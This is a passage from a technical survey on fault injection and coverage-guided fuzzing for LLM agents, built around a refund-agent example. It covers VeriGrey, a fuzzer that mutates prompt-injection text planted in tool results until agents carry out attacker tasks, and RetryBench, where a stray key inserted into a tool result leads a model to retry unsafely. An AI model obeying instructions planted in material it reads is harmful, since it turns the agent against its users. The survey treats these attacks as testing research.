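| Orders service and email fail | O, M, P, R, E, T | none | none | yes |
| Orders service returns a stale record | O, P, R, E | none | none | no |

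Tool coverage reaches six out of six after the first four runs, before the tester has tried any two faults together. It also does not record the refund retry.

Transition coverage counts each of the three fallbacks as new once and does not count runs that only combine them. If the fallbacks are independent, a fuzzer guided by transitions would keep four seeds (the undisturbed run and one for each fallback). Sequence coverage counts every combination as new, so a fuzzer guided by sequences would keep eight. With ten independent fallbacks, the two fuzzers would keep 11 and 1,024 seeds, respectively.

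The four seeds are enough to find every harmful pair in this task. Each seed's run contains calls that the fuzzer can fault next. For example, the run with a failed orders service includes a call to the mailbox, so adding one fault to that run can produce the combination of O and M. If the fuzzer tries every additional fault on every seed, it tests 4 single faults and 9 different pairs, which makes 13 fault sets instead of 127. At 32 runs per set, plus 32 undisturbed runs, the total number of runs falls from 4,096 to 448.

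A fuzzer can safely discard runs with two recoveries only if the recoveries are independent. An agent might recover from any two faults but lose track of the task after three, and the fuzzer would miss this failure because it would never try the third fault.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way every time. If it sometimes reads the policy first, the run P, O, R, E adds two new transitions, P→O and O→R, without any fault. The failed orders service added the same number. A tester can reduce this false novelty by first recording a set of runs without injected faults. If the agent reads the policy first in 20% of runs, 20 recordings have a 99% chance of including that sequence. They have about a two-in-three chance of missing a variation that occurs in 2% of runs.

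### Arguments and results

The stale record in the last row of the table is a more serious problem. Suppose the customer has already been refunded 30 dollars of an 80-dollar order, and the orders service returns a record from before that refund. The agent then refunds 80 dollars instead of the remaining 50. The tool names are the same as in an undisturbed run, so none of the three measures registers the run as new. The outcome check in the original example would also pass it, because that check counts refunds but does not check their amounts.

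*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent transfers money using a stale account number. That one argument causes the harm, and the rest of the call is normal.

Including the arguments in each label exposes the error, because a refund of 80 dollars then differs from a refund of 50. But the email's text is also an argument, and the agent words it slightly differently each time, so 32 undisturbed runs might produce 32 different sequences. The Good–Turing formula would then estimate the chance that the next run is new at 32/32, or 100%, and the estimate would stay there however long the campaign lasted. A fuzzer using this rule would keep every run, so it would have no guidance.

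The tester can instead choose which arguments to keep in the label. For the refund agent, a label could include the order number, amount and recipient, and leave out the message text. This separates the wrong refund from the rewording, but only because the tester already knew that amounts matter. The tester would still miss an error in the text, such as an email promising a second payment.

The label should also record whether each call succeeded or failed. Otherwise, a run in which both refund attempts fail and the agent emails the customer to apologise has the same label, O, P, R, R, E, as a run in which the second attempt succeeds.

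A language model can group texts that differ only in wording. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one this way in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* to test customer-service agents that they can observe only through a chat window. The model reads all the recorded conversations, draws up a common list of activities and labels every reply with one of them, so three different ways of asking for a booking reference become one activity. The activities and the observed steps between them form a graph, and the tool writes tests for points where the agent ought to check something before going on.

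On four agents, these tests covered an average of 39 to 46 distinct checkpoints per agent. The average fell by 2 to 7 when Lin and colleagues gave the test writer a summary of the graph instead of specific places to target. Using the graph to choose targets therefore helped the tests cover more checkpoints, but the experiment did not count failures.

Grouping by activity would also stop reworded emails from counting as new. However, an email about 50 dollars and one about 80 could both naturally be labelled "confirms the refund", so the grouping could hide the stale record again. The tester would still have to keep the amount separately.

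### Measures with a fixed list of targets

Of the measures so far, only tool coverage has a natural maximum. Other researchers start from a list of what an agent is supposed to be able to do, so they can also report what the tests missed.

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) measures coverage against a graph of the agents and tools declared in the program. The graph's edges show which tools each agent may use, which tools it must not use, and which agents it may hand over to. Coverage is the share of these agents and edges that the tests have exercised. A forbidden edge counts as tested only if there is evidence that the restriction took effect, such as a refused call, because the absence of a call does not show that the restriction was applied.

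For each edge, a language model writes a user request meant to trigger it, runs the request and revises it up to five times. In one system, it took four attempts to get an assistant to hand a conversation to the Spanish-speaking agent, because the assistant kept answering the request itself. Across ten systems, the generated requests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool edges and 31 of 41 handovers. They also led agents to attempt 23 of 248 forbidden tool uses. Most of the misses involved agents several handovers away from the start, or agents with overlapping roles. These results come from single runs with one small model, so some edges might behave differently on another try.

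Kahani and Bagherzadeh also injected faults into a customer-service system with two tools. Each tool returned an error in one test and a malformed result in another. All four tests passed, because the agent called the right tool, didn't crash and didn't show the raw error to the user. But the agent sometimes turned the malformed result into a plausible answer, which passed the check. Like coverage based on tool names, edge coverage records that the agent used a tool but not what it did with the result.

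Bhardwaj combines five measures, each between 0 and 1. The example values below are for a hypothetical set of refund tests.

| Part | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used ÷ tools available | 6/6 = 1 |
| Paths | Distinct sequences of actions and tools seen ÷ estimated total | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| States | 1 − e^(−*s*/λ), for *s* distinct states seen and λ expected | *s* = λ = 12 gives 0.63 |
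| Boundaries | Extreme argument values tried ÷ all listed extremes | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Models | Language models tested ÷ models the agent should support | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The estimated number of paths comes from another formula used in ecology,

$$d+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where *d* is the number of distinct paths seen, *f*₁ the number seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. If the tests have shown eight paths, four of them once and two of them twice, the estimate is 8 + 16/4 = 12. Adding free-text arguments to the paths would break the formula, because no path would ever appear twice and *f*₂ would be zero.

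The state measure replaces the unlimited number of real states with a finite set of abstract ones, which the tester has to define. A test suite that reached all 12 hand-written labels for the refund agent would still score only 0.63, because the formula approaches 1 without reaching it.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five parts, so it is zero if any part is zero. In the example it is 0.56. Repeating the same tests with a second language model raises it to 0.64, although the tester has injected no new fault. None of the five parts measures faults in tool results, and the stale record would affect them only if the wrong amount happened to create a new abstract state or hit a listed extreme.

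Bhardwaj proposes that higher coverage should correlate with finding more bugs, but doesn't report testing this. In the experiment that compared ways of detecting changes in agents, every agent passed every test, so the results can't show whether coverage predicts failures. A statistical comparison of features such as response length and the structure of the steps still detected changes 86% of the time, which shows how easily an agent's behaviour can change without making it fail a test.

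### Written instructions as conditions to test

A third kind of list comes from instructions written for the agent. Many agents can load a skill, a reusable document that explains how to do a certain kind of work. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) rewrites each testable instruction in a skill as a constraint of the form "When this condition holds, the agent shall do that". A run covers the constraint if the condition arises, and the run then passes or fails that constraint depending on what the agent did.

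Tan and colleagues extracted 4,283 constraints from 202 skills belonging to 87 benchmark tasks. Five pairings of agent and model covered between 38.7% and 45.5% of them on average. The pairing with the highest task success, 53%, covered 43.6% of the constraints, and the one with the lowest, 33%, covered 43.7%. Within each pairing, successful runs covered more than unsuccessful ones, by about ten percentage points on average, but still left out much of what the skills described.

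A language model judged whether each run covered each constraint. In a sample of 359 cases, its labels matched human labels 89% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 98% of the time. Errors at this rate have little effect on an average over thousands of constraints, but a fuzzer might keep a run because of a single constraint that the model wrongly marked as covered.

Unlike the other measures, this one can help a tester choose which fault to inject. Suppose the refund policy says, "When a refund request returns an error, check the payment records before trying again." That condition never arises in an undisturbed run, so the constraint stays uncovered, and the tester can see from its wording that the fault to inject is an error on a refund request. A tester can't work out which fault to inject from a missing transition such as R→R. But if the policy doesn't mention stale records,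 it produces no constraint about them.

### Similar texts and active neurons

A tester could compare trajectories by meaning instead of writing labels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A run would count as new if its embedding were far enough from those of all earlier runs. This would avoid treating every reworded email as new. However, changing 50 dollars to 80 in a trajectory of several thousand words would probably change the embedding very little, and adding a long, harmless apology could change it more.

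Chen and colleagues also consider similarity of meaning an unreliable sign of whether two unsafe runs have the same cause, so they compare runs by what would prevent them. For every unsafe case in an existing benchmark, a model writes a short safety rule that stops the agent from repeating the behaviour. Chen and colleagues reduce these rules to a small set and add them to the agent's instructions one at a time. A newly generated case counts as uncovered if the agent still behaves unsafely with all the rules in place.

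Across three benchmarks and 12 simulated environments, more than 20% of the generated cases were uncovered in this sense. The definition suits the refund agent well. The rule "Check that the order record is current" would prevent the stale refund however the agent worded its email, while a rule about retries would not. However, the tester has to keep rerunning the case as the rules accumulate. The measure also applies only to runs that are already unsafe, so a fuzzer can't use it to choose which successful runs to develop.

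The remaining option is to measure coverage inside the model. Branch coverage is of little use on neural networks, so *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed a measure that counts a neuron as covered once an input pushes its output above a threshold.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) later tested neuron coverage on image classifiers and other networks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They changed standard attacks to generate inputs that also activated more neurons. The resulting test sets exposed fewer defects, looked less natural, and produced wrong answers concentrated in fewer classes. A high share of active neurons was therefore a poor goal in itself.

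A language model has even more internal variation to count, and rewording an email changes the model's activations as well as the email's text. The tester also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service usually don't provide. Activations might still show something that tool calls can't, such as whether the model treated an old record as suspicious, but the tester would first have to know which activations carry that information.

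### VeriGrey and the value of tool feedback

VeriGrey, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, is a full greybox fuzzer for agents, with seeds, mutations, energy and a coverage signal. It looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The planted text reaches the agent through a tool result, as a fault would, but VeriGrey doesn't test timeouts, errors or stale data.

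The fuzzer wraps every tool so that each call leaves a record of the tool's name and arguments. It then applies three rules:

1. If the agent carries out the attacker's task, VeriGrey saves the planted text as a successful attack.
2. Otherwise, it keeps the text as a seed if the run produced a sequence of calls that no earlier run had produced.
3. It gives a seed one mutation for a new tool, one for a new transition and one for a new sequence, so a seed gets at most three.

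Using only tool names, VeriGrey would generate three mutations of the refund run with a failed orders service and two of the run with a retried refund. It would discard the stale record without mutating it. If the labels also included arguments, VeriGrey would keep the stale record, but it would also keep the reworded emails.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They ran one campaign of up to 100 agent runs for each of the benchmark's 97 user tasks. Each campaign had an average of 8.7 attacker tasks, and the score is the share of these that the agent carried out at least once.

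VeriGrey scored 70.7% with GPT-4.1, compared with 37.7% for a baseline that ignored the tool calls. The scores were 47.4% and 36.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 81.7% and 67.6% with Qwen-3 235B. All three models date from 2025, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current agents.

The 33-point gap with GPT-4.1 isn't due to coverage alone. VeriGrey also has a language-model mutator that fits the planted text to the user's task, and the baseline lacks it. Zhang and colleagues removed the mutator's knowledge of the task and the tool feedback separately:

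| Set-up, with GPT-4.1 | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.7% | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% |
| VeriGrey without task-aware mutation | 44.0% | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% |
| VeriGrey without feedback | 59.6% | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7% | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% |

Removing the coverage feedback lowered VeriGrey's overall result by 11.1 points, but it still led the baseline by 21.9 points, about two thirds of the original gap.

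The results on the hard tasks, which need more steps or more sensitive actions, are the best evidence that feedback helps. Removing feedback halved the score on them, from 43.3% to 21.6%. We would expect this from the example of the four nested conditions, because a search gains more from keeping partial successes when a goal requires more steps. But the version with feedback but without task-aware mutation scored only 13.4% on the hard tasks, barely more than the baseline, so knowing that an attempt had made progress was of little use unless the mutator could build on it.

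That dependence matters for fault injection because many of its changes are all or nothing, such as taking a server down, whereas a planted text can gradually be made more persuasive. A fuzzer of tool faults therefore has to make progress mainly by combining faults and moving them to other calls. The refund example shows how new transitions can guide it to such combinations, but we can't estimate from VeriGrey's results how much that would help.

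The 11.1-point drop may also reflect more than the choice of seeds. In the full system, the mutator receives the list of tools that the agent called in the failed attempt, which it can use to work out what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the reduced version as using no tool feedback, but they specify only that it keeps every text and mutates each one once. If the mutator also stopped receiving the tool calls, some of the drop came from worse mutations rather than worse seed selection.

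VeriGrey shows that feedback can help within 100 runs, a practical number for a tester of agents. Its score suits the search for attacks, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. To measure a fall in the success rate, a tester would still need dozens of repeated runs for each candidate the fuzzer finds.

### FLARE and the role of the outcome check

FLARE, which Hui and colleagues published in April 2026, tests programs in which several agents work together. A language model reads the program's source code and lists the behaviours expected of each agent, along with a few abnormal ones such as staying silent for three turns. It also lists the orders in which the agents are permitted to act. Intra-agent coverage is the share of the listed behaviours that the tests have produced, and inter-agent coverage is the share of the listed orders. A language model also decides which behaviours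 and orders each run matches.

The fuzzer changes the program's configuration by raising or lowering an agent's temperature, switching an agent to another family of models, or rearranging the initial order of the agents where the program allows it. If a test increases either kind of coverage, FLARE becomes more likely to choose the same seed and the same kind of change again. It injects no faults into tools, and it keeps the user's task the same because a different task would need a new list of expected behaviours. Because the fuzzer can switch models, some of the failures it finds may come from running an agent on a model its developer never intended to use.

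Hui and colleagues tested FLARE on 16 open-source programs of 80 to 550 lines each. It reached 96.9% inter-agent coverage, compared with 87.4% for the best of three other fuzzers. Their intra-agent coverage was almost the same, at 91.1% and 90.1%. Many of these programs are too simple for the measures to guide a search. Where the agents must act in a fixed order, a single normal run covers the only permitted path. With abnormal behaviours excluded, FLARE and its closest competitor both reached 100% intra-agent coverage on every program.

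FLARE reported 61 failures, of which 5 were crashes. Among the other 56, an agent analysed property listings in Milan instead of Rome, as instructed, and some programs carried on after finishing their task. The other fuzzers reported only crashes, between 2 and 6 each.

This difference can't be credited to coverage, because the other fuzzers could detect only crashes. FLARE also uses one language model to compare the log of a run with the expected behaviour and a second to review the first model's findings. The other fuzzers would not have reported an agent that analysed the wrong city. FLARE found 5 crashes, and the best competitor found 6. On Workflow Designer, all four fuzzers reached 100% inter-agent coverage, so the five additional failures there can't come from covering more paths.

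Another result points to the outcome check. Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro as the model behind FLARE. Inter-agent coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6% and intra-agent coverage from about 91% to 82%, but the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. They attribute the increase to the newer model being better at recognising subtle departures from the expected behaviour. The coverage figures aren't directly comparable, because the new model also generated its own lists of behaviours and paths, which changed the denominators.

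FLARE's evaluation doesn't include a version that keeps the outcome check and the mutations but chooses seeds at random. That comparison is needed to measure what coverage contributed. A first step that needs no new agent runs would be to apply FLARE's outcome check to the logs of the other three fuzzers, to see how many of the 56 failures they had also triggered.

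## Distance to a target condition

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any test that does something new, which suits a tester who doesn't know what might be wrong. Directed fuzzing instead searches for a specific event that the tester has chosen. The tester might want to run 500 lines that a programmer has just changed, or reproduce a crash that a user reported at a certain line without sending the file that caused it. For the refund agent, the event might be a second refund to the same customer. To guide the search, the fuzzer needs a measure of how close each run came to the event.

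### AFLGo on a small graph

*Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Pham and colleagues, 2017) extends AFL into a directed fuzzer called AFLGo. The tester names one or more target lines. Before fuzzing starts, AFLGo computes distances to those lines using the call graph (which functions call which) and each function's control-flow graph (the possible jumps between its basic blocks).

1. A function's distance to a target function is the smallest number of calls that leads there. With several targets, AFLGo combines the distances *d*₁, *d*₂, … into 1/(1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + …). The paper calls this the harmonic mean, although it leaves out the usual factor for the number of targets.
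2. A target block has distance 0. A block that calls a function leading to the target gets 10 times that function's distance. Any other block gets the number of jumps to such a calling block plus that block's distance, combined in the same way if there are several.
3. A seed's distance is the ordinary average over all the blocks its run executed.
4. AFLGo rescales the seeds' distances so that the nearest seed has 0 and the furthest has 1.

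Under the harmonic formula, a function close to one target has a smaller distance than a function midway between two. A function two calls from each of two targets has a distance of 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, and a function one call from the first and three from the second has a distance of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. An ordinary average would give both a distance of 2.

Consider a program whose target is in the function `copy`:

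```
main:    A → B → C → D    (D calls parse)
         B → A            (read another header line)
parse:   F → G            (G calls decode)
decode:  calls copy
```

`parse` is two calls from `copy`, so D has distance 20, and C, B and A have 21, 22 and 23. `decode` is one call away, so G has 10 and F has 11. Three seeds leave this path at different points (exit blocks, which lead nowhere, don't count):

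| Seed | Blocks executed | Distance | Rescaled | Energy factor at *t* = *tₓ*/2 | Energy factor at *t* = *tₓ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | A | 23 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| y | A, B, C | 22 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| z | A, B, C, D, F | 19.4 | 0 | 14.7 | 26.9 |

The last two columns come from AFLGo's annealing schedule, named after the slow cooling of metal. With *d̃* for the rescaled distance and *tₓ* for a time that the tester sets, the schedule computes

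$$T=20^{-t/t_x},\qquad p=(1-\tilde d)(1-T)+0.5\,T,$$

and multiplies the energy AFL would give the seed by 2^(10*p* − 5). At the start *T* is 1, every factor is 1, and AFLGo behaves like AFL. As *T* falls, energy moves to the near seeds, up to a limit of 32 times the normal amount. The delay is there because the nearest seed may sit on a path that no input can complete, while a more distant one has a way through. In their own example, Böhme and colleagues let the exploration last 20 of 24 hours.

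AFLGo reached target locations in the code 3 to 11 times faster than AFL in the image library LibPNG, and 1.5 to 2 times faster in Binutils. When directed at the code change that introduced Heartbleed, a data-leaking bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, AFLGo exposed the bug in 19 minutes on average. Katch, a tool that uses a constraint solver to generate inputs, did not find it in a day.

### Where the distance misleads

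Repeated blocks can easily skew a run's average distance. If seed z had a long header and went through A and B 20 times each, its distance would be 952/43 = 22.1, and it would rank behind seed y, which never left `main`. WindRanger, a later fuzzer, therefore averages only over blocks where a run can still turn away from the target.

A harder problem is that the graphs contain paths no run can take. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics*, show this with a real bug in cxxfilt, a tool that makes compiled names readable. In a simplified version of the code, the crash needs a large number at the start of the text when a certain function reads it. The first seed lacks only that number. The second takes a branch that has just checked that the next character is *not* a digit, so it can't crash until a separate flag changes as well. Because the second seed's branch is shorter,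 Zhang and Zhang calculate a distance of 5.64 for it and 5.75 for the first, so AFLGo would work on the second seed first. (They average harmonically over the run, unlike AFLGo's own paper, but an ordinary average gives the same order.) WindRanger also ranks the two seeds in the wrong order, as does DAFL, which follows the flow of data instead of jumps.

Other successors changed how distance is measured. UAFuzz, from *Binary-level Directed Fuzzing for Use-After-Free Vulnerabilities*, looks for inputs that make a program use memory after releasing it, and considers the order in which a run reaches its targets. *Attention Distance* (2025) keeps AFLGo but replaces its distances with weights that a language model assigns to each statement.

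### Predicted call stacks

Zhang and Zhang replace distance with a score based on a predicted call stack. Their fuzzer, Staczzer, asks a language model to predict which calls will be in progress when the program crashes. A seed's score is the number of places on the predicted stack that its run reached. In the cxxfilt example, the promising seed reaches two of the three places on the stack and the hopeless one reaches one.

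They also tried a more detailed guide, the full set of blocks that a crashing run executes. It brought no significant gain over the call stack when they supplied the true block set and the true call stack. They attribute this to small mutations changing the set of executed blocks erratically. They traced each crashing input back through the seeds it descended from. Overlap with the full block set fell at some point on the way to the crash in 71.9% of these lines of descent, compared with 25.9% for the call stack.

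Call stacks are also far easier to predict than full control flow. Two coding agents with models from late 2025 had F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.72 on call stacks and 0.21 and 0.17 on full control flow. F1 combines the share of predicted places that are right with the share of right places that the model predicted.

On 41 known vulnerabilities, with 40 runs each, Staczzer was on average 2.13 to 3.14 times as fast as five other fuzzers, with the largest gain over AFLGo. Plain AFL, which has no target, did better than AFLGo on this set and as well as DAFL. The directed fuzzers' times include the code analysis they do beforehand, but the result is still poor for graph distance. Scoring seeds by every call that might lead to the target, without a prediction, gave only a marginal gain over AFL. Staczzer also found ten new vulnerabilities in Binutils.

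### Conditions written by an agent

*Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changes the program under test and leaves the fuzzer as it is. An agent reads the code and writes conditions that any run must meet on its way to the target. The program stops as soon as a run fails a condition, which saves time. Meeting a condition counts as new coverage, so an ordinary fuzzer keeps the input that met it.

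One target is a LibPNG bug that needs an image file with a colour palette. The code handles each part of the file in its own branch of a loop, and the branches are equally far from the target, so AFLGo doesn't favour inputs that reach the palette branch. Locus first wrote a check for a palette just before the target, where it was nearly useless because the program already made a similar check. It then moved the check to the point where the program starts reading image data, since the format requires the palette to come earlier. With those three added lines, AFLGo's average time to the bug fell from 20 hours to 2.5.

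A wrong condition would discard runs that reach the target. Locus therefore uses symbolic execution, which reasons about many inputs at once, to look for a run that breaks the condition and still reaches the target. Without this check, the relocated conditions slowed AFL++ on four of five bugs. The time to find one bug rose from 43 minutes to over 9 hours, but with the check it was 11 minutes.

Zhu and colleagues report that Locus speeds up eight fuzzers by an average of 41.6 times, and AFLGo by an average of 17 times. A few very large speedups raise these averages. For AFLGo, one bug has a speedup of 206 times, while the median over the 20 bugs with a ratio is below 4. That median is still a large gain for 72 cents of model use per target. In separate campaigns on widely used software, fuzzers with Locus found at least seven previously unknown bugs.

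### A second refund as the target

An agent's model has no call graph, but a tester can write conditions for its run by hand, much as Locus does for code. Many payment systems accept an idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that the system can recognise a repeat and pay only once. A double refund could then come about in four steps:

1. The agent sends the refund request.
2. The payment system records that refund.
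3. The network loses the response.
4. The agent sends the request again with a new key.

The simplest distance is the number of conditions a run has not met. Since the order matters, as it does for UAFuzz, a stricter version counts a condition as met only if the run has met all the earlier ones.

| Run | Conditions met | Distance, any order | Distance, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can't read the order and stops | none | 4 | 4 |
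| Request never arrives, agent retries with a new key | 1, 4 | 2 | 3 |
| No fault | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Response lost, agent retries with the same key | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Response lost, agent retries with a new key | all | 0 | 0 |

The gradations rank the runs badly. The second run is one change from a double refund, yet the ordered distance puts it behind a run with no fault at all. The agent in that run has shown that it changes the key after a timeout, which is the hard part. The tester only has to move the fault from before the refund to after it. The agent sees the same timeout either way, so it will probably change the key again. The fourth run, ranked closest, needs the agent to behave differently, and no obvious fault would cause that.

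In the four-character example from AFL, the fuzzer had to search for every step. Here the agent's normal behaviour meets the first two conditions, and a single well-timed fault meets the third. Whether a run reaches the target then depends on the fourth, but all runs that fail at that condition have the same number of conditions met. For this target, the chain of conditions is therefore more useful as a specification of the fault than as a distance measure for guiding the search.

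### What happens at the last step

Xu's November 2026 study of idempotent tool actions covers the part of the chain outside the model. In one experiment, the response was lost or delayed after the action had taken effect, and the software repeated the request. Each of the three simpler set-ups duplicated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, while the full set-up never did. All 66 trials involved adding an alert or writing a ticket. The other 34 moved a case from one state to another, and the target rejected the second request because the case had already left its earlier state. If a refund worked the same way, by moving an order from "paid" to "refunded", nothing the agent did could cause a double refund.

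When Xu disabled the step that queries the target about an interrupted action, there were still no duplicates, but on the Linux machine all 100 outcomes stayed ambiguous. A search for double refunds would miss these runs, even though the software can't determine whether the customer has been paid.

Xu fixed the model's actions before injecting faults, so those results can't show whether agents retry, or with which key. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran live agents on six simulated services, in 25,930 runs with nine models. When the action had taken effect and only the response was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had taken effect before retrying. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 simulated seconds later, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing and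 they sent the request again.

Li then let every action that a repeat could duplicate accept a key, and recorded which keys the agents used when they retried such late requests:

| Keys | Retries | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Same key on both requests | 432 | 0 |
| No key on the first request | 56 | 68% |
| New key on the retry | 2 | 2 |

Condition 4 as written above almost never occurs. About 38 of the 40 duplicates came from a first request without a key. A tester who stopped every run that didn't show "a new key on the retry" could have thrown most of them away, which is the mistake that Locus needs symbolic execution to avoid. The condition should say that the two requests don't share a key. No comparable check exists for a language model's choices, so a tester can only compare the conditions with duplicates that have already occurred. (Li's figures come from actions such as charges,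 posts and emails. The refund call in that simulation is harmless to repeat.)

A tester may be able to influence the last step through what the agent reads. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave models a timeout, a valid key and one extra line showing an invalid key. When the invalid key was labelled a "candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions and with the invalid one in 11. When it was labelled an "alternative key string", Luna retried with the valid key in 39 decisions and never with the invalid one. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. Across all the wordings, Luna made 48 unsafe retries, all with the displayed invalid key rather than an invented one. Inserting a stray key into a tool result is therefore more promising than waiting for the agent to make one up.

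The new key may also come from the software around the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key computed from the agent, the action, its content and the current time period. If the software recomputes the key for each attempt, a retry in the next period gets a new key, and a retry with a reworded note might too. Distance in the ordinary sense would be useful here, because the seconds left in the period show how much more delay the tester needs.

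The tester has to read conditions 2 and 3 from the tools' logs, not from the trajectory. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) base their model of such failures on this difference between what happened outside the agent's software and what the software observed. They list eight recurring anomalies, each of which could serve as a target. They also examined the standard descriptions of 98,291 public MCP tools and found only coarse hints about how a call behaves, so a tester can't yet derive the conditions from them.

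No published search appears to direct tool faults towards a named failure of an agent. The closest is VeriGrey, by Zhang and colleagues, which tries to get the agent to carry out an attacker's task. It changes planted text rather than tool faults, and it keeps runs that produce new sequences of tool calls, whether or not they get closer to the attacker's task.

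## Lineage and redundancy in distributed systems

Lineage-driven fault injection starts with a successful run and works out which faults could have prevented that success. It needs only that run, whereas directed fuzzing needs a tester who can name the failure in advance. Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein introduced the method in 2015. *Data-centric Programming for Distributed Systems* (Alvaro, 2015) describes it in full.

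Lineage-driven fault injection has two premises. The first is that fault tolerance is redundancy, meaning that a system survives a fault because it has another way to reach the same outcome. The second is that tracing how a success came about takes less work than searching forward from the start for anything that might go wrong. If a set of faults leaves one complete way to reach the outcome intact, the system should still succeed, so the tester can skip that set.

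### How Molly breaks a replicated write

Suppose a client stores a record on two replicas, A and B. It sends the record to both in the first time step, and the write is complete as soon as one of them acknowledges it. If neither does, the client sends the record again. The outcome check requires that once the client has an acknowledgement, at least one running replica holds the record.

Molly, the prototype that Alvaro and his colleagues built, would test this program as follows:

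1. It runs the program without faults and confirms that the outcome is correct.
2. It extracts the outcome's lineage, the record of which steps and data contributed to it. Molly accepts programs in Dedalus, a language of if-then rules. Each time a rule fires, Molly stores the facts that the rule used, so it can trace any outcome back to its origins.
3. It divides the lineage into supports, each a set of steps that together suffice for the outcome. Here, one support is that the message reached A and A kept running, and the other is the same for B.
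4. It writes each support as a clause, which states that at least one of these steps must fail.
5. It gives the clauses to a SAT solver, a program that looks for ways to make a logical formula true. Each solution is a hitting set, a fault set that includes at least one fault from every clause.
6. It runs the program again with one of these fault sets. If the outcome check fails, Molly has found a bug. If the check passes, the program must have used another support, which further faults would have to break as well.

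With *L* for a lost message and *C* for a crashed replica, the clauses for the write are

$$(L_A\lor C_A)\land(L_B\lor C_B).$$

The four faults can form 16 sets, and nine of them hit both clauses. Four of these are minimal, meaning that removing any fault would leave a support intact. Each minimal set combines one fault for A with one for B. If the tester permits at most one crash and allows message loss only in the first step, three minimal sets remain.

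If Molly first drops both messages, the client receives no acknowledgement and sends the record again, and both replicas store it. The second attempt adds two supports. No permitted fault set can break both, because the network can't lose the new messages and only one replica may crash.

Molly's third run exposes the bug by dropping the message to B and crashing A just after A acknowledges the record. The client does not send the record again because it has received the acknowledgement, and no running replica holds a copy. If A had crashed before acknowledging the record, the client would have sent it again and B would have stored it. Molly therefore treats a crash at each time step as a separate fault.

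Alvaro describes a similar bug in the message queue Kafka. A partition cut two of the three replicas off from the leader and from ZooKeeper, which kept the list of up-to-date replicas. ZooKeeper removed both from the list, leaving only the leader. The leader accepted a write, acknowledged it without copying it anywhere, and crashed. Kafka's replication and ZooKeeper each worked as designed, but together they lost the write.

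### The failure specification

Any distributed program would break if a tester could lose every message, so Molly needs a failure model that limits the faults. Alvaro calls this model the failure specification. It consists of three numbers: the last time step of the run, the last step at which the network may lose messages, and the largest number of nodes that may crash. For example, ⟨6, 4, 1⟩ describes a run of six steps with message loss allowed in the first four and at most one crash. The steps after the last permitted loss give the program time to recover. If the second number is 0, nodes may crash, but every message sent by a running node arrives.

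These limits also determine the size of the search. Three nodes can send each other six messages per step, so allowing losses in two steps gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Allowing one crash as well raises this to about 40,700. Unless the tester sets the limits by hand, Molly raises them gradually until it finds a bug or runs out of time.

### A match between programmer and adversary

Alvaro explains the method as a match between a programmer and an adversary, played by Molly. The programmer submits a protocol, and the adversary studies the lineage of a fault-free run and chooses some permitted faults. If the protocol survives, the adversary may study the new run and try again.

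In Alvaro's example, node A has to deliver a record to nodes B and C. If any running node has the record at the end, all running nodes must have it. The adversary may drop messages in the first two steps and crash one node.

| Round | Protocol | Adversary's move | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends the record once | Lose the message to B | Adversary |
| 2 | A sends the record at every step | Lose the first message to B, then crash A once C has the record | Adversary |
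| 3 | Every node that has the record sends it at every step | None available | Programmer |
| 4 | As in round 3, but nodes stop sending once they receive acknowledgements | Several, each of which triggers new attempts | Programmer |
| 5 | Each node passes the record on once, when it first receives it | Lose A's message to B and C's message to B | Adversary |

The protocol in round 2 repeats its messages but relies on one sender, while the protocol in round 5 has several senders that each try only once. The round 5 protocol comes from the research literature and is correct in a network where nodes crash but messages always arrive. The programmer lost by using it in a network that could drop messages.

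Rounds 3 and 4 show how much the length of the search depends on what happens in a run without faults. In round 3, such a run already contains enough supports to show that the adversary can't win. In round 4, the extra attempts appear only when acknowledgements are missing, so Molly has to inject faults to discover them. In a later test with higher limits, Molly cleared the round 3 protocol in 11 runs and the round 4 protocol in 673, even though the round 4 protocol had about 260,000 times fewer possible fault combinations. The refund agent resembles the round 4 protocol because its mailbox search and ticket comment may appear only after a fault.

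### Seven bugs and seven certificates

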